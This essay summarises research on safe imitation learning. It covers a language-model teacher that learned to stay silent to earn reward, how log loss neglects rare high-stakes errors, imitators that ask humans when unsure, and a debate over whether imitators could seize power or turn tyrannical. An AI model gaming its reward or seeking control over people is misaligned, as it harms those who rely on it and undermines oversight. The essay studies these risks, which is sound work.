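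To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, with more reward for more positive replies from the student. The model had an allowance of 10 or 20 nats for departing from the original model over the whole conversation. It learned to stay silent much of the time, because the student then often stayed silent too, which counted as neutral. An allowance of 10 nats lets the model always do something the original would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. Another language model, asked to compare conversations, preferred the original teacher to the retrained one at least 84% of the time.

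The experiment shows that a small error in a predictor can become a large error in behaviour when later training rewards it. The silent teacher is harmless, though, and nothing in the experiment involved planning to gain power.

### Frequency and stakes

Average log loss weights each situation by how often it arises, not by what is at stake. Suppose a clerk who pays invoices makes 100 decisions a day. Once in 100,000 decisions, or about every four years, she gets an invoice on which the supplier's bank account has changed. One in ten of these invoices is fraudulent. The clerk was fooled once and now believes that most are, so she phones the supplier 99% of the time. Her colleagues hardly think about fraud and phone only 10% of the time. Her exaggerated fear is a quirk by the standard of accurate beliefs, but it offsets a bias that her colleagues share.

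An imitator trained mainly on her colleagues gives a 10% probability that she will phone. This error adds 2.2 nats to its loss on each such invoice, but only 0.00002 nats to its average loss per decision. Missing a harmless quirk in how she words her emails, which adds 0.077 nats on one decision in five, would raise the average loss about 700 times as much. Training would therefore do far more to correct the imitator's predictions of her wording than its predictions of her phone calls.

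Suppose her firm runs a thousand copies of the imitator, each making 10,000 decisions a day. Together they handle 100 changed accounts a day, ten of them fraudulent. If a phone call always exposes the fraud, the clerk would miss one fraud every ten days at this workload, while the copies would miss nine a day. At $20,000 per fraud, the firm would lose $180,000 a day on average with the copies and $2,000 with the clerk. The copies also share the same weakness, so a fraudster who gets past one can get past the others.

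Log loss gives an especially small penalty for assigning a low probability to something people never do. An imitator that gives a 1% probability to something the clerk would never do, such as deleting the firm's accounts, incurs a loss of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If this error affects one decision in 100,000, it adds a ten-millionth of a nat to the average loss, yet the thousand copies would delete the accounts about once a day.

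Developers could give extra weight to high-stakes situations during training, but they would have to identify those situations in advance. They would also need examples, and a year of the clerk's records would probably contain no changed account.

It isn't safe to ignore an error just because it concerns a quirk or barely affects the average loss. The clerk's imitator has human values and common sense, yet it still costs the firm a lot of money. But it doesn't threaten humanity, which was the danger Cohen mainly had in mind.

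### Asking when unsure

Cohen's imitator has a safeguard against errors of this kind, because it hands a decision to a person when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda used a slightly different test in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the imitator asks when plausible models of the person disagree. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the person by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
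2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the clerk's imitator has two models of her. One predicts that she phones 10% of the time and has a weight of 0.9. The other predicts 99% and has a weight of 0.1. The imitator keeps both. The lowest probability either model gives to phoning is 0.10, and the lowest either gives to paying without phoning is 0.01, so the imitator asks the clerk the remaining 89% of the time. If she phones the first three times it asks, the wrong model's weight falls below the threshold, which fixes an error that ordinary training would do little to fix. From then on, the imitator stops asking and phones 99% of the time.

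As long as the true model of the person is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. It therefore can't acquire dangerous habits that the person doesn't have. The paper proves three main results:

- If the true model has a starting weight of w, the imitator keeps it forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
- The chance of asking, cubed and added up over all decisions, has an expected total of at most (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³. Questions therefore become rare, though they may never stop. For example, a chance of 1/√t on decision t would satisfy a limit of this kind and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million decisions.
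- An event that would have been extremely unlikely if the person had made every decision is also unlikely when the imitator takes over.

These guarantees hold the whole time the imitator is learning, but they can be very loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the limit on the cubed total is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An imitator could ask about every decision for a firm's entire existence without exceeding that limit.

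The imitator did much better in a small simulation, in which it recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations. Clients were set to leave once they had strong evidence that the recommendations didn't match their tastes, but none left.

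The proofs assume that the true model of the person is on the imitator's list, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic. The designers also have to set α well below that model's starting weight, which they can only estimate. The result about unlikely events requires the world to respond the same way whether the person or the imitator acts. The exact method also takes far too much computation to be practical. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no leading language model was trained this way and that approximating the method may need new ideas.

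### How many questions would it need?

Cohen's post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, led to a discussion of how often the imitator would have to ask. One commenter imagined N decisions and a list of N models, only one of which is right. On each decision, either a different wrong model predicts that the right action would be a catastrophe, or all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. If the true model starts with a very small weight, the number of questions could be enormous.

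Cohen replied that this was far-fetched, because real observations would quickly eliminate most of the wrong models. The important quantity is the ratio of the remaining harmful models' total weight to the true model's weight. Another commenter sketched a method in which the number of questions depends mainly on this ratio, at least for people who always act the same way in the same situation. A ratio of ten adds about ten questions, while a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, which one participant thought quite possible, adds more than 10³⁰. Nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate the ratio for a real system.

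Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the list of models with an assumption about similarity in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They first prove that, in general, any learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then show how a learner can avoid both outcomes when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. With enough time, the learner becomes almost as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

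The method relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This is plausible for steering a car, where a slightly different bend needs slightly different steering. It would fail for the clerk if the learner treated two invoices as similar because they differed only in a few digits of the account number.

A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. It proves that an agent can approach its mentor's average performance even when some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice. But the guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of features that describe a situation, increases. The limit on the total shortfall after T decisions grows roughly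 as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million decisions, the limit on the average shortfall falls by about 97% with one feature but by less than half with ten.

### When people themselves are the danger

Asking a person helps only if the person gives a good answer. Cohen suggested judging any worry about an imitator by considering what the real people would do if the imitator called them in. If they were well-adjusted, he didn't expect them to cause a disaster, however strange the situation became. Dai was less sure, because imitations that manage other imitations might, for example, develop ambitions to take over the world or panic on realising what they are.

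Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly. The extinction part of this argument is strong. But people may have failed to gain total control because they lacked the ability, not the desire, so history doesn't show what they would do with much greater power. The argument also doesn't rule out an imitator that becomes a tyrant, since many people have attempted tyranny and some have achieved it on a smaller scale.

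Many fast copies could have powers that nobody in the training data ever had. In the thread, Cohen thought operators could control even seven billion copies, since people have often kept power over large populations. Dai replied that such arrangements have not been very robust, and that so much power might corrupt the operators.

More accurate imitation would not solve these problems. If power would corrupt the person in the records, it would also corrupt a perfect imitation of that person. If most people freeze or run the wrong way in a building fire, an imitator that has learned this shared bias will do the same. Deferring to a person wouldn't help either, because the person would be just as new to the situation and would have less time to think.
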